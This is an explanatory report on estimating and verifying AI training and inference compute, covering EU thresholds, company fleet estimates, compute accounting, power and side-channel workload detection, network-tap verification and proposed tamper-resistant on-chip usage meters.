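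The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) offer two approaches, which match the two formulas above. In the hardware-based approach, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak rate and their average utilization. In the architecture-based approach, the developer calculates the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. The developer can use either, but must keep a record of its method. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

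The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer judges to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin covers most honest uncertainty about utilization. A developer that knows its chip-hours exactly but can place its utilization only between 25% and 45% could report the result for 35% and stay within the margin. The margin also means that a developer reporting a figure just below the 10²⁵ threshold could actually be above it. A reported 7.7 × 10²⁴ could be as high as 10²⁵, so only a developer that reports less than 7.7 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold even in the worst case.

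A 30% margin seems reasonable for a regulator that wants to know roughly how large a model is and can ask for the records. It would be too wide for an agreement between rivals, because 30% of the 10²⁵ threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly enough to train DeepSeek-V3 from scratch.

### What "compute use" means in company estimates

The best public estimates for whole companies measure capacity, not operations performed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much running capacity each of five American developers had for research, training and inference, regardless of who owned the chips. It describes these figures as estimates of compute use, but gives them in H100e, a unit of capacity.

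| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is based on the 1.9 GW of computing capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, and that a GPU in the newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts. At those rates, 1.9 GW could power 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to provide 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales, so its estimate falls between the two.

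Spending provides a second estimate. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100e at year-end, close to the estimate from electricity. For the end of 2024, the two methods agree less well, giving 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from electricity.

The DeepMind figure needs more guesswork, because Epoch AI has to decide how much of Google's running capacity went to DeepMind rather than to cloud customers, advertising and other products. Its central estimate is 46%, with a range of 32% to 67%. Most of the uncertainty comes from how Google divides its chips internally, which location checks wouldn't reveal.

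None of these figures measures how many operations a company performed. In 30 days, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would produce about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations at 35% of the 16-bit peak, but only 4.5 × 10²⁶ at 10%. The audits of cloud capacity that Avellar and Grunewald propose would not measure operations performed either.

How companies divide compute between activities is also known only approximately. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. R&D had a larger share in 2024, and most of that year's R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

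Even if spending or capacity is split evenly between R&D and inference, operations may not be. If R&D averaged 35% of peak and inference 10%, R&D would account for 78% of operations. These utilization rates are illustrative, and the gap may be smaller in practice because R&D now includes a lot of text generation for reinforcement learning.

### Why outsiders overestimated Claude's training compute

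Developers usually keep the compute behind each model secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate it. Anthropic disclosed some information about its models' training compute in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

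Anthropic's statement applies only to "most" models, so the largest could have used more, and it gives a ceiling rather than a figure for each model. Anthropic did clarify that the total includes training after the initial stage, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov explained how an earlier estimate might have gone wrong. Nesov had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The revised guess cuts the active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion and the training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. The model-side formula shows how much this matters:

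6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

Training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, because the number of tokens is set in proportion to it, so a model 31% smaller needs less than half the compute. Halving the tokens per parameter makes the total reduction about fourfold. But Nesov also now assumes training in 16-bit rather than 8-bit, which halves the speed, so the estimated hardware falls only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. Nesov chose the new inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, so they can't confirm it. The revision does show that reasonable-looking guesses can make a compute estimate wrong by a factor of four.

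The reported training cost of an older model, Sonnet 3.7, gives some independent support for the claim that it used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to a note reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic did not consider Sonnet 3.7 a 10²⁶ FLOP model, and the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours. Running at 35% of their 16-bit peak, the chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, well under 10²⁶.

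A developer can have a very large fleet even if it trains each model with relatively little compute. Epoch AI attributes 1.19 million H100e to Anthropic at the end of 2025. Running at 35% of its 16-bit peak, that fleet could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days. A 90-day run of that size would need about 37,000 H100s, or 3% of the fleet, and experiments, other models and customers' requests could easily occupy the rest. Estimating a model's training compute from the size of its developer's fleet therefore requires guessing what share of the fleet trained it, and guessing 10% instead of 3% would more than triple the estimate.

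Anthropic's capacity has grown since then. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 2.3 million H100e for the whole quarter. The true number could be lower, because the spending covers more than chips and rental prices rose during the year.

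Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead, the same threshold the EU uses for systemic risk.

More direct evidence of how a company divides its compute may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures the company has begun to publish. Anthropic produces the figures itself, but it plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to internal systems and data so that they can monitor such measures.

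## Can use be established by measuring from outside the chip?

Evaluators invited by a company can read its internal records. A verifier who suspects that the company, or the state behind it, has falsified those records needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an electricity meter, a network cable or a cloud provider's bills. Compute accounting uses this evidence to find how much of a site's compute is not explained by the declared workloads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

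A small remainder in the account is acceptable because Baker and colleagues want to catch only large-scale use, by which they mean thousands of chips over several months. But an honest account can leave a large remainder too.

### Three ways to balance the account

Baker and colleagues set out three methods, which use the two utilization ratios from the previous section. MFU counts only the operations a model needs, while HFU also counts repeated ones.

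| Method | How the verifier estimates total use | How much of it declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Count active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU) |
| Infer operations from power | Convert measured power draw into operations | Declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU) |
| Match signatures | Count active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose measurements fit the pattern expected of a declared job |

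Each method also needs proof that the declared jobs really ran as described, which the verifier might get by re-running parts of them.

Chip-hours are the easiest of these quantities to measure. An electricity meter on each server's power supply can show when the server was running, and seals and cameras can protect the meter. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Determining how much work an active hour represents is harder, because utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%.

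### The efficiency assumption on 10,000 chips

Suppose the imaginary party's 10,000 chips are H100s and all were active for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. The party declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations of 16-bit training, and the verifier assumes an MFU of 50%.

An H100 running at 50% of its 16-bit peak performs 1.78 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At that rate, the declared work would take 5.05 million chip-hours. The other 2.15 million chip-hours, or 30% of the total, look undeclared.

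But if the party's true MFU was 35%, each chip-hour yielded only 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the declared work needed all 7.2 million chip-hours. The party hid nothing, yet it still faces suspicion of a secret project that, at 50% MFU, could have performed 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the main training of DeepSeek-V3 required.

The verifier could avoid this false alarm by assuming 35%. Then a party that secretly reached 50% could finish the declared work in 5.05 million chip-hours, use the other 2.15 million for something else and still present an account that balanced.

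An honest party's unexplained share is 1 − (true MFU ÷ assumed MFU), and the share a dishonest party can hide is 1 − (assumed MFU ÷ true MFU). The table applies these formulas to an honest party with a true MFU of 35% and a dishonest one with a true MFU of 50%.

| MFU the verifier assumes | Share of chip-hours that looks undeclared at the honest party | Share the dishonest party can hide |
|---|---|---|
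| 35% | 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 13% | 20% |
| 45% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 0% |

Changing the assumption reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the verifier has to narrow the range of MFUs that a party might plausibly have reached.

Baker and colleagues would assume a high MFU, so that unexpected efficiency gives nobody room to cheat, and then try to limit the false alarms. They suggest using the best MFU that developers achieve in practice on similar jobs, not a large overestimate. The verifier could also help an inefficient prover reach that level. This would hand over some technology, which a rival government might resist, but the gain is limited because developers already commonly reach about 50% in training. Finally, the verifier could watch for a change in the chips' physical signature, since a software change that raised MFU might also alter the pattern of power draw.

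These remedies suit training better than inference. If the verifier assumed that chips run at 50% of peak, a site answering users' requests at 5% of peak would leave 90% of its chip-hours unexplained. Inference would need its own assumption, and the verifier would again have to know how the hours were divided between training and inference.

### Why power does not fix the number of operations

Measuring the work directly would remove the need to guess an MFU. Every operation costs energy, so Baker and colleagues propose multiplying a chip's power draw at each moment by its energy efficiency at that moment and adding up the results:

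total operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *E*(*t*) d*t*

Here *P* is power in watts, or joules per second, and *E* is the number of operations the chip gets from each joule. The meter supplies *P*. The verifier has to infer *E*, which depends on what the chip is doing:

- Number format matters most, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less energy.
- Moving data between memory and processor uses power without adding to the count of operations.
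- A higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage.
- Cooling limits the clock speed. Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day while it trained Llama 3.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much these factors matter on Nvidia's A100. Changing the number format from 32-bit to 8-bit cut the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers being multiplied changed that energy by a factor of 1.9. The platform did not allow the clock to be varied, so the paper took a further factor of about 1.5 for voltage from device physics.

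With the measured factors combined, an operation can take between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Weighting operations by bit length, as TPP does for capacity, would shrink that range by a factor of four, leaving a sixfold uncertainty.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham then asked how much hidden work a verifier could fail to notice, even with a perfect meter and proof that the declared job ran in its declared format. They express the answer as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in that format. Two limits apply. The hidden work has to fit within the energy that the verifier can't account for, and it has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

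hidden work ≤ the lesser of *h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *c* + *b* and (1 − *h*) × *g*

In this formula, *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work uses between *r*₀ and *r*₁ of energy per operation, and the hidden work uses at least *c*. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and *g* is the speed of the hidden work's format relative to the declared work's format.

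For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work, the A100 measurements give *r*₀ = 1.10, *r*₁ = 2.19 and *c* = 0.51 picojoules, with *b* = 0.26 and *g* = 2. Each declared operation leaves up to 1.09 picojoules in doubt, enough for about two hidden ones. The worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of capacity:

0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16, and (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

So the verifier can't rule out hidden operations amounting to 1.16 times what the whole machine could have performed in the declared format. This is an upper bound, because a real schedule might not reach every extreme at once. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of jobs that drew equal energy, with extra work in one job of each pair. The extra work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

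Additional evidence lowers the bound. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Proof of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| A re-run of the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| An assumption that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads measured on the A100 | 0.071 |
| A narrower range for idle power | 0.059 |

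The improvement from 1.16 to 0.34 depends on knowing the clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to observe that from outside the chip. Without the clock speed, a re-run leaves the bound at about 1. The two lowest figures also depend on assumptions about what a cheater would run. The energy readings came from the chip's own counter in a laboratory, whereas a meter on the power cable would also measure conversion losses and cooling. For now, power seems a worse guide to total operations than chip-hours multiplied by a guessed MFU.

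Even an exact count of executed operations would leave room for dispute about how many were recomputation. Suppose a declared training run needed 10²⁵ operations and the chips executed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier assumes no repetition, a third of the executed operations look undeclared. If the verifier accepts 1.5 executed operations per needed operation, a prover who repeats nothing can hide 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Repeating the entire forward pass raises this ratio to only 1.33, so the prover would have to account for the rest in some other way.

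Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on a maximum ratio in advance. Banning recomputation would simplify the count but make training much less efficient. The ban also conflicts with assuming the best achievable MFU, so a verifier can't apply both to the same training run. Inference doesn't have this problem because it normally involves no recomputation.

### Recognizing work by its signature

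Power measurements are more useful for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing. In training, chips repeat a cycle of computing, exchanging results and updating the model. Inference is less regular because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Classifiers trained on data such as power draw and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The operators in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and Ansari wrote in April that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads.

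*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that uses nine standard readings Nvidia chips report about themselves, taken once a second. The classifier reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but it caught only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguised workloads. The readings also come from hardware that the operator controls, so a determined operator might falsify them.

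Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that weakness in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by using a current probe that belongs to the verifier. They recorded 1,610 traces from a single GPU, 680 of them from disguised work. Their classifier was 97% accurate on model families it had not seen before. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% for one kind of disguise, but a second test for the moment when training updates the model raised it to at least 98%.

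A classifier trained on known disguises may miss a new one. The signature method of Baker and colleagues instead checks whether the chip's behaviour matches the particular jobs that the prover declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this method on one Nvidia H200. Kimpson trained the monitor only on recordings of permitted activity (reading prompts, writing text and sitting idle). It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

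That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem at scale. Over 7.2 million chip-hours, one alarm every 8.8 hours comes to about 800,000 alarms a month. But the rate is based on a single alarm, so it is unreliable. A verifier could choose to respond only when many chips raise alarms together, as they would during a large training run, though nobody has tested this yet. The experiment also used a small model (168 million parameters) and an operator who did not adapt to the detector.

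The method depends heavily on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left out the recordings of idle time, the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97% of idle periods, so a verifier would quickly notice the mistake. Contaminated recordings are more dangerous because they give no such warning. If the operator runs training during the recording session, the monitor can classify training as normal and miss it later. Running known training as a test exposes some of these failures, but not all.

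Probes on every chip would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a single power meter for a whole site could detect the rhythm of a large training run, which repeats about once a second. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

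In small-scale training experiments, the most effective disguise raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. A prover who needed roughly two to four times as much compute would find it much harder to stay within the amount that a compute account leaves unexplained. These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a mathematical model rather than a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

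A signature that looks like the declared job's shows what kind of work the chip did during the hour, but not how much of it the chip completed. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature.

### Cloud bills and allocation records

A provider that rents out chips already records each customer's chip-hours. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers use these records to report each customer's compute twice a year. The provider would use the formula from the EU's hardware-based approach, add up the compute for the customer's jobs, and check the total against the chip-hours it billed.

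The reports would be in FLOP, but the figures would often be calculated from chip-hours. If the provider has not measured utilization, the proposal lets it use a default value or an estimate from power draw. If the default is 40%, a customer billed for a million H100-hours would appear to have used 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the customer was actually serving requests at 5% of peak, the true figure would be 1.8 × 10²³, an eighth as much. An auditor should therefore ask for the chip-hours and the utilization separately.

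Billing data are still among the few sources available today. Ansari classifies them as deployable now because providers already collect them for commercial reasons. A provider with no stake in the customer's project also has good reason not to undercount hours it could charge for.

That protection disappears when the provider and the user are the same company, as with Google and Google DeepMind, or when both answer to a government that wants to cheat. Customers can also split their work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a shared reporting system like the one banks use against fraud, and acknowledge that chip owners could falsify the records that most of their proposals rely on. Such audits fit a domestic rule or an export licence better than an agreement between rival states.

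### Recorded traffic and re-run jobs

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP reveal too little to prevent covert AI development. Cankaya would record enough evidence to identify every individual job. The proposed system works as follows:

1. Devices called network taps copy all data entering or leaving a group of AI chips. For each block of data they compute a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the block.
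2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps the data and files a list of which hashes belong to which job.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers inside the data centre.
4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the job and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. If everything agrees, the verifier learns only that the sample passed.

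Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because the prover, the verifier and a third party would each supply some of the sealed computers, and no result could leave until all of them agreed.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a prover who falsified 1% of the records. For the same chance of catching one who falsified 0.1%, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks. These numbers don't depend on how many records the site produces, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

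However, the sample covers only what the taps recorded. A hidden job that sent nothing across the tapped boundary would leave no false record to find. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that taps at the edge of a data centre don't directly prevent covert work, but make it harder to get the results out.

Some information could still escape inside legitimate traffic. A language model's output can vary slightly between runs, and a prover could use this variation to carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 fully occupied GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. They assume that the prover controls every output, so this is a worst case.

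Making re-runs match exactly would close most of that gap. AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. To reproduce a job exactly, the sealed computers need information about the type of chip, the software version, how the job was divided among chips and how many requests each chip processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction in software for a model with 4 billion parameters, but the program is a proof of concept that has not been optimized for speed.

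Exact re-runs could also help with the 10,000-chip example. Rounding errors depend on the software and the arrangement of the chips, so a verifier can use them to tell which version of a program produced an output. The verifier could then estimate how efficiently that version ran instead of choosing between 35% and 50%. This would make it harder for a prover to run fast code and declare slow code. Cankaya lists this kind of resource accounting as ongoing, unpublished work by others.

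Most of the system exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their recording device in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, some 2,500 times as much. A working device seems achievable, because other researchers have built network equipment that removes hidden messages from traffic at full speed, and stock exchanges already record their traffic with commercial taps. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Training would be harder to monitor than inference, because training chips exchange far more data. The taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or sample its fastest internal links.

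Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed computers. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. In one test that Cankaya cites, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, although the same chip could do the underlying arithmetic in less than a second.

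## What would an on-chip usage meter have to add?

Sensors outside a chip give only indirect evidence of how much arithmetic it does, but counters built into the chip already record much of it. Engineers use these counters to find slow or idle hardware. A usage meter, a protected counter in or beside the chip that records its work and signs the record, could start from the same measurements. It would also have to withstand interference from the chip's owner, which today's counters cannot.

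### What chips already count

The best-known reading, "GPU utilization", indicates little about how much arithmetic the chip does. Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t Struct Reference* (2025) defines it as the percentage of the last sampling period in which at least one program was running on the chip. A program that ran for the whole period on only one of an H100's 132 processing units would still give a reading of 100%.

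Nvidia's *Profiling* page describes more detailed counters. SM activity, like the SM utilization in Alibaba's records, includes time the processing units spend waiting for memory. Tensor activity is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working. Tensor cores are the circuits that multiply matrices, and they do nearly all the arithmetic in an AI model.

Chips with GPU utilization close to 100% can differ roughly tenfold in how much arithmetic they do. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured the throughput of matrix multiplications on an H100 while they ran. They reached only 6.5% to 12.7% of peak when the chip generated text for one to eight users at a time, but most reached 73% to 97% when it read new prompts. GPU utilization would be close to 100% on a chip that did either task without a break, because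 some program would always be running.

Tensor activity comes closer to a count of operations, but it also depends on clock speed. In Nvidia's own demonstration on an A100, tensor activity was 93%, yet the chip delivered about 253 TFLOP/s, or 81% of its peak of 312. A clock running below its maximum speed would explain the gap. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, correct for this by combining two readings:

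share of peak speed = tensor activity × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

The H100's tensor cores have a maximum clock speed of 1,830 MHz. If they are active in 40% of cycles at 1,600 MHz, the chip runs at 0.40 × 1,600 / 1,830 = 35% of its peak. That is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in 16-bit arithmetic and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ in 8-bit, so the verifier also needs to know the number format. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists separate tensor-core readings for several formats, including 16-bit and 8-bit.

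Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, tested the method on 608 of the company's training jobs. The counters gave an average utilization of 25.0%, and the training software reported 25.1%. For individual jobs, the two figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, partly because the software was wrong. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported an MFU of 54%, but the counters gave 26%. The software had counted about three times too many operations for an unusual model design. A verifier who accepted its figure would have credited the job with more than twice the work the chips had done, and the excess could have concealed a hidden job.

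### Why an owner's data is weak evidence against the owner

Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use, already collects most of the readings this method needs. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists clock speed, tensor activity, memory activity, power, and the number of bytes chips send to one another. Nvidia could probably estimate how many operations any chip has performed if its owner reports honestly.

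A program on the owner's computers, called an agent, sends the readings to Nvidia. Nvidia's *Usage* guide explains how an administrator can stop the agent, switch off some of its components, disconnect it from Nvidia's service or have it write to local files instead. An administrator can also pause the counters themselves, which Nvidia recommends when a developer's tool needs the same hardware. The readings are blank during a pause, so the owner can easily give an innocent explanation for a gap in the record. The running total for energy resets whenever someone reloads the driver.

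An owner could also send invented numbers, because the agent's code is public and a competent programmer could write a version that does this. The agent identifies itself to Nvidia with a token stored on the owner's machine. The token links the data to an account but doesn't prove that a chip produced it.

Fleet Intelligence does include a signature from the chip, which it uses for attestation. Nvidia's launch announcement describes attestation as a check, daily or on demand, that a GPU's firmware and configuration match approved versions. The announcement does not mention signed usage figures. A chip could therefore pass attestation while the agent running alongside it reported false tensor activity.

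Nvidia built the tool to help owners run their fleets, and none of this matters for that purpose. Like billing records, the tool's data is also better evidence about a cloud company's customers than about the company itself.

### What to count, and in what unit

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists things a meter could count, including time, energy, arithmetic operations, clock cycles, and data moved to memory or between chips. The list is drawn from earlier work at the research organization RAND.

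Clock cycles are the simplest thing for a meter to count. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the researcher James Petrie favours them because they are relatively easy to track, hard to tamper with and a reasonable proxy for operations. But a chip can spend a cycle waiting for data, so a cycle count gives only an upper limit on operations. For the imaginary party whose 10,000 chips were active 60% of the time, it would lower the monthly limit from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with a true figure of 6.2 × 10²⁴.

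To measure the compute actually used more closely, the meter has to count operations, with a separate total for each number format. It should include the ordinary arithmetic circuits as well as the tensor cores, because a prover could move hidden work to circuits the meter didn't count. On an H100, the ordinary circuits reach 67 TFLOP/s at 32 bits, about 7% of the tensor cores' 16-bit rate.

The agreement must also say whether padding counts. Tensor cores multiply blocks of fixed size and fill any unused rows with padding. On the H100, a 16-bit block has at least 64 rows, so a chip generating text for one user uses one row and wastes at least 63. Siavashi and colleagues calculate that measured hardware throughput overstates useful matrix arithmetic by a factor of 8 to 64 in the small batches they tested. The error is much smaller for the large multiplications typical of training. Pedersen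 and colleagues found an average overhead of 2% to 3% when the matrices were large and fitted the blocks well.

Counting everything the chip executes is probably the better rule, because it needs no judgement about which operations were useful. But a site serving a few users at a time would then appear to do far more work than its models need.

Counts of data moved can help a verifier judge what kind of work a chip did. But Nvidia's counters record traffic between chips at both ends, so adding the bytes sent to the bytes received would count every transfer twice.

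Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) found in tests for *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that one standard reading, SM utilization, sometimes exceeded another, GPU utilization, which they had assumed was impossible. An agreement would therefore need to define every reading exactly, even the standard ones, and test the definitions on real chips.

The meter can then convert its totals to one unit if it weights each operation by its bit length, as TPP does. The chip should also report the separate totals so that the parties can change the weights later.

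An ordinary 64-bit counter can hold values up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak would perform more operations than that in just over five hours, and the counter would then start again from zero. A meter would have to use a longer counter or count in larger steps, such as billions of operations.

### A counter that the owner cannot reset unnoticed

O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset today's performance counters, which helps with debugging but makes the counters unusable as a meter. They propose a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off.

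The meter would have to keep its total when the chip loses power, which is hard. Flash memory can store a number without power, but it is too slow for a counter that changes trillions of times a second, and it wears out if the chip writes to it too often. The chip could save the total once an hour, but an owner could then cut the power just before each save and erase the record of almost an hour's work every time.

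O'Gara and colleagues suggest two defences. A small capacitor could store enough energy to save the latest total when the power fails. Or the chip could round its total up each time it starts. If it added an hour's worth of operations at peak speed, the owner would gain nothing by cutting the power, but every restart would also inflate an honest owner's total. Ten restarts in a month would add 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations to an H100's record, about 6% of a typical month's work if the chip averages 24% of its peak. The capacitor seems fairer, with rounding as a backup in case the capacitor fails.

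The meter also has to tie its totals to a particular chip. As in a location check, the chip signs a fresh random number from the verifier, so an owner cannot resend last month's report. Here the signature also covers the chip's identity, firmware version and totals.

A signature proves only that a total was signed with the chip's key. If the owner can alter the total on its way from the counter to the signing circuit, the chip will put a valid signature on a false total. The counter, the signing circuit and the connection between them therefore all need protection from tampering. The key must also be protected from extraction, because an owner who had it could sign any total.

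Some chips will not report because they are broken, unplugged or hidden. The verifier can assume that each of these chips ran at its peak for the whole period until the owner shows otherwise. This is less harsh if the meter keeps a lifetime total. If a chip misses its March report but reports in April, the difference between its February and April totals covers both months, so usage stays unknown only for chips that never report again.

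### From one counter to a national total

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s with meters and 20,000 older A100s without them. The verifier wants to know how much work these chips did in 30 days.

1. At the start of the month, one H100 reports lifetime totals of 3.1 × 10²¹ operations at 16 bits and 1.2 × 10²¹ at 8 bits. At the end, it reports 3.6 × 10²¹ and 1.4 × 10²¹.
2. The verifier checks both signatures and subtracts. The chip did 5 × 10²⁰ operations at 16 bits and 2 × 10²⁰ at 8 bits.
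3. Counting each 8-bit operation as half gives 6 × 10²⁰ for the month, or 23% of the chip's peak.
4. The verifier does the same for every chip that reports, accepting each chip's identity only once. In this example, 99,000 chips report and average the same amount.
5. For the 1,000 silent H100s and the 20,000 A100s, the verifier sets a range from zero to continuous work at peak speed.

| Group | Chips | Lowest (operations) | Highest (operations) |
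|---|---|---|---|
| Metered and reporting | 99,000 | 5.94 × 10²⁵ | 5.94 × 10²⁵ |
| Metered but silent | 1,000 | 0 | 0.26 × 10²⁵ |
| No meter | 20,000 | 0 | 1.62 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 120,000 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |

The older chips account for about 6% of the country's peak capacity but 86% of the uncertainty. The range is wide enough to hide more than five training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Finding every H100 that isn't reporting would hardly narrow it, while unplugging the A100s while an inspector watches would remove most of it. The total also leaves out any chips missing from the registry, and a meter can't correct that omission.

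Adding up operations this way does not double count, because each chip counts only its own arithmetic, whoever owns or rents it.

A limit on a single training run is harder to check because the verifier has to know which chips worked on the run, and a developer could leave some of them out of its report. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could authenticate one another before exchanging data, which would help show what chips belonged to a cluster. They warn that a developer might still split a run between clusters that appear to be separate.

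The reports should also reveal no more than the agreement needs. Per-second readings could expose a developer's methods or a military's activity. For a national cap, a few totals per chip per month are enough. A sealed computer that both sides trust could check the signatures inside the data centre and release only the sum. More detail would make it easier to match the totals with declared jobs, so the parties would have to decide how much secrecy to give up for a better check.

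### What a perfect count would still leave open

A reliable count of operations would settle much of the dispute over efficiency in compute accounting. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s and 9 × 10²⁴ declared operations, the verifier couldn't tell an honest party from a more efficient cheat with a hidden project. Meters would show a total of about 9 × 10²⁴ for the honest party and about 1.28 × 10²⁵ for the cheat, leaving 3.8 × 10²⁴ of the cheat's operations unexplained.

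The cheat might attribute the extra operations to recomputation, which could account for up to 3 × 10²⁴ of them. To test this, the verifier could re-run a few steps of the declared job on a metered chip and count the operations. If those steps involved no recomputation, the verifier could reject the explanation.

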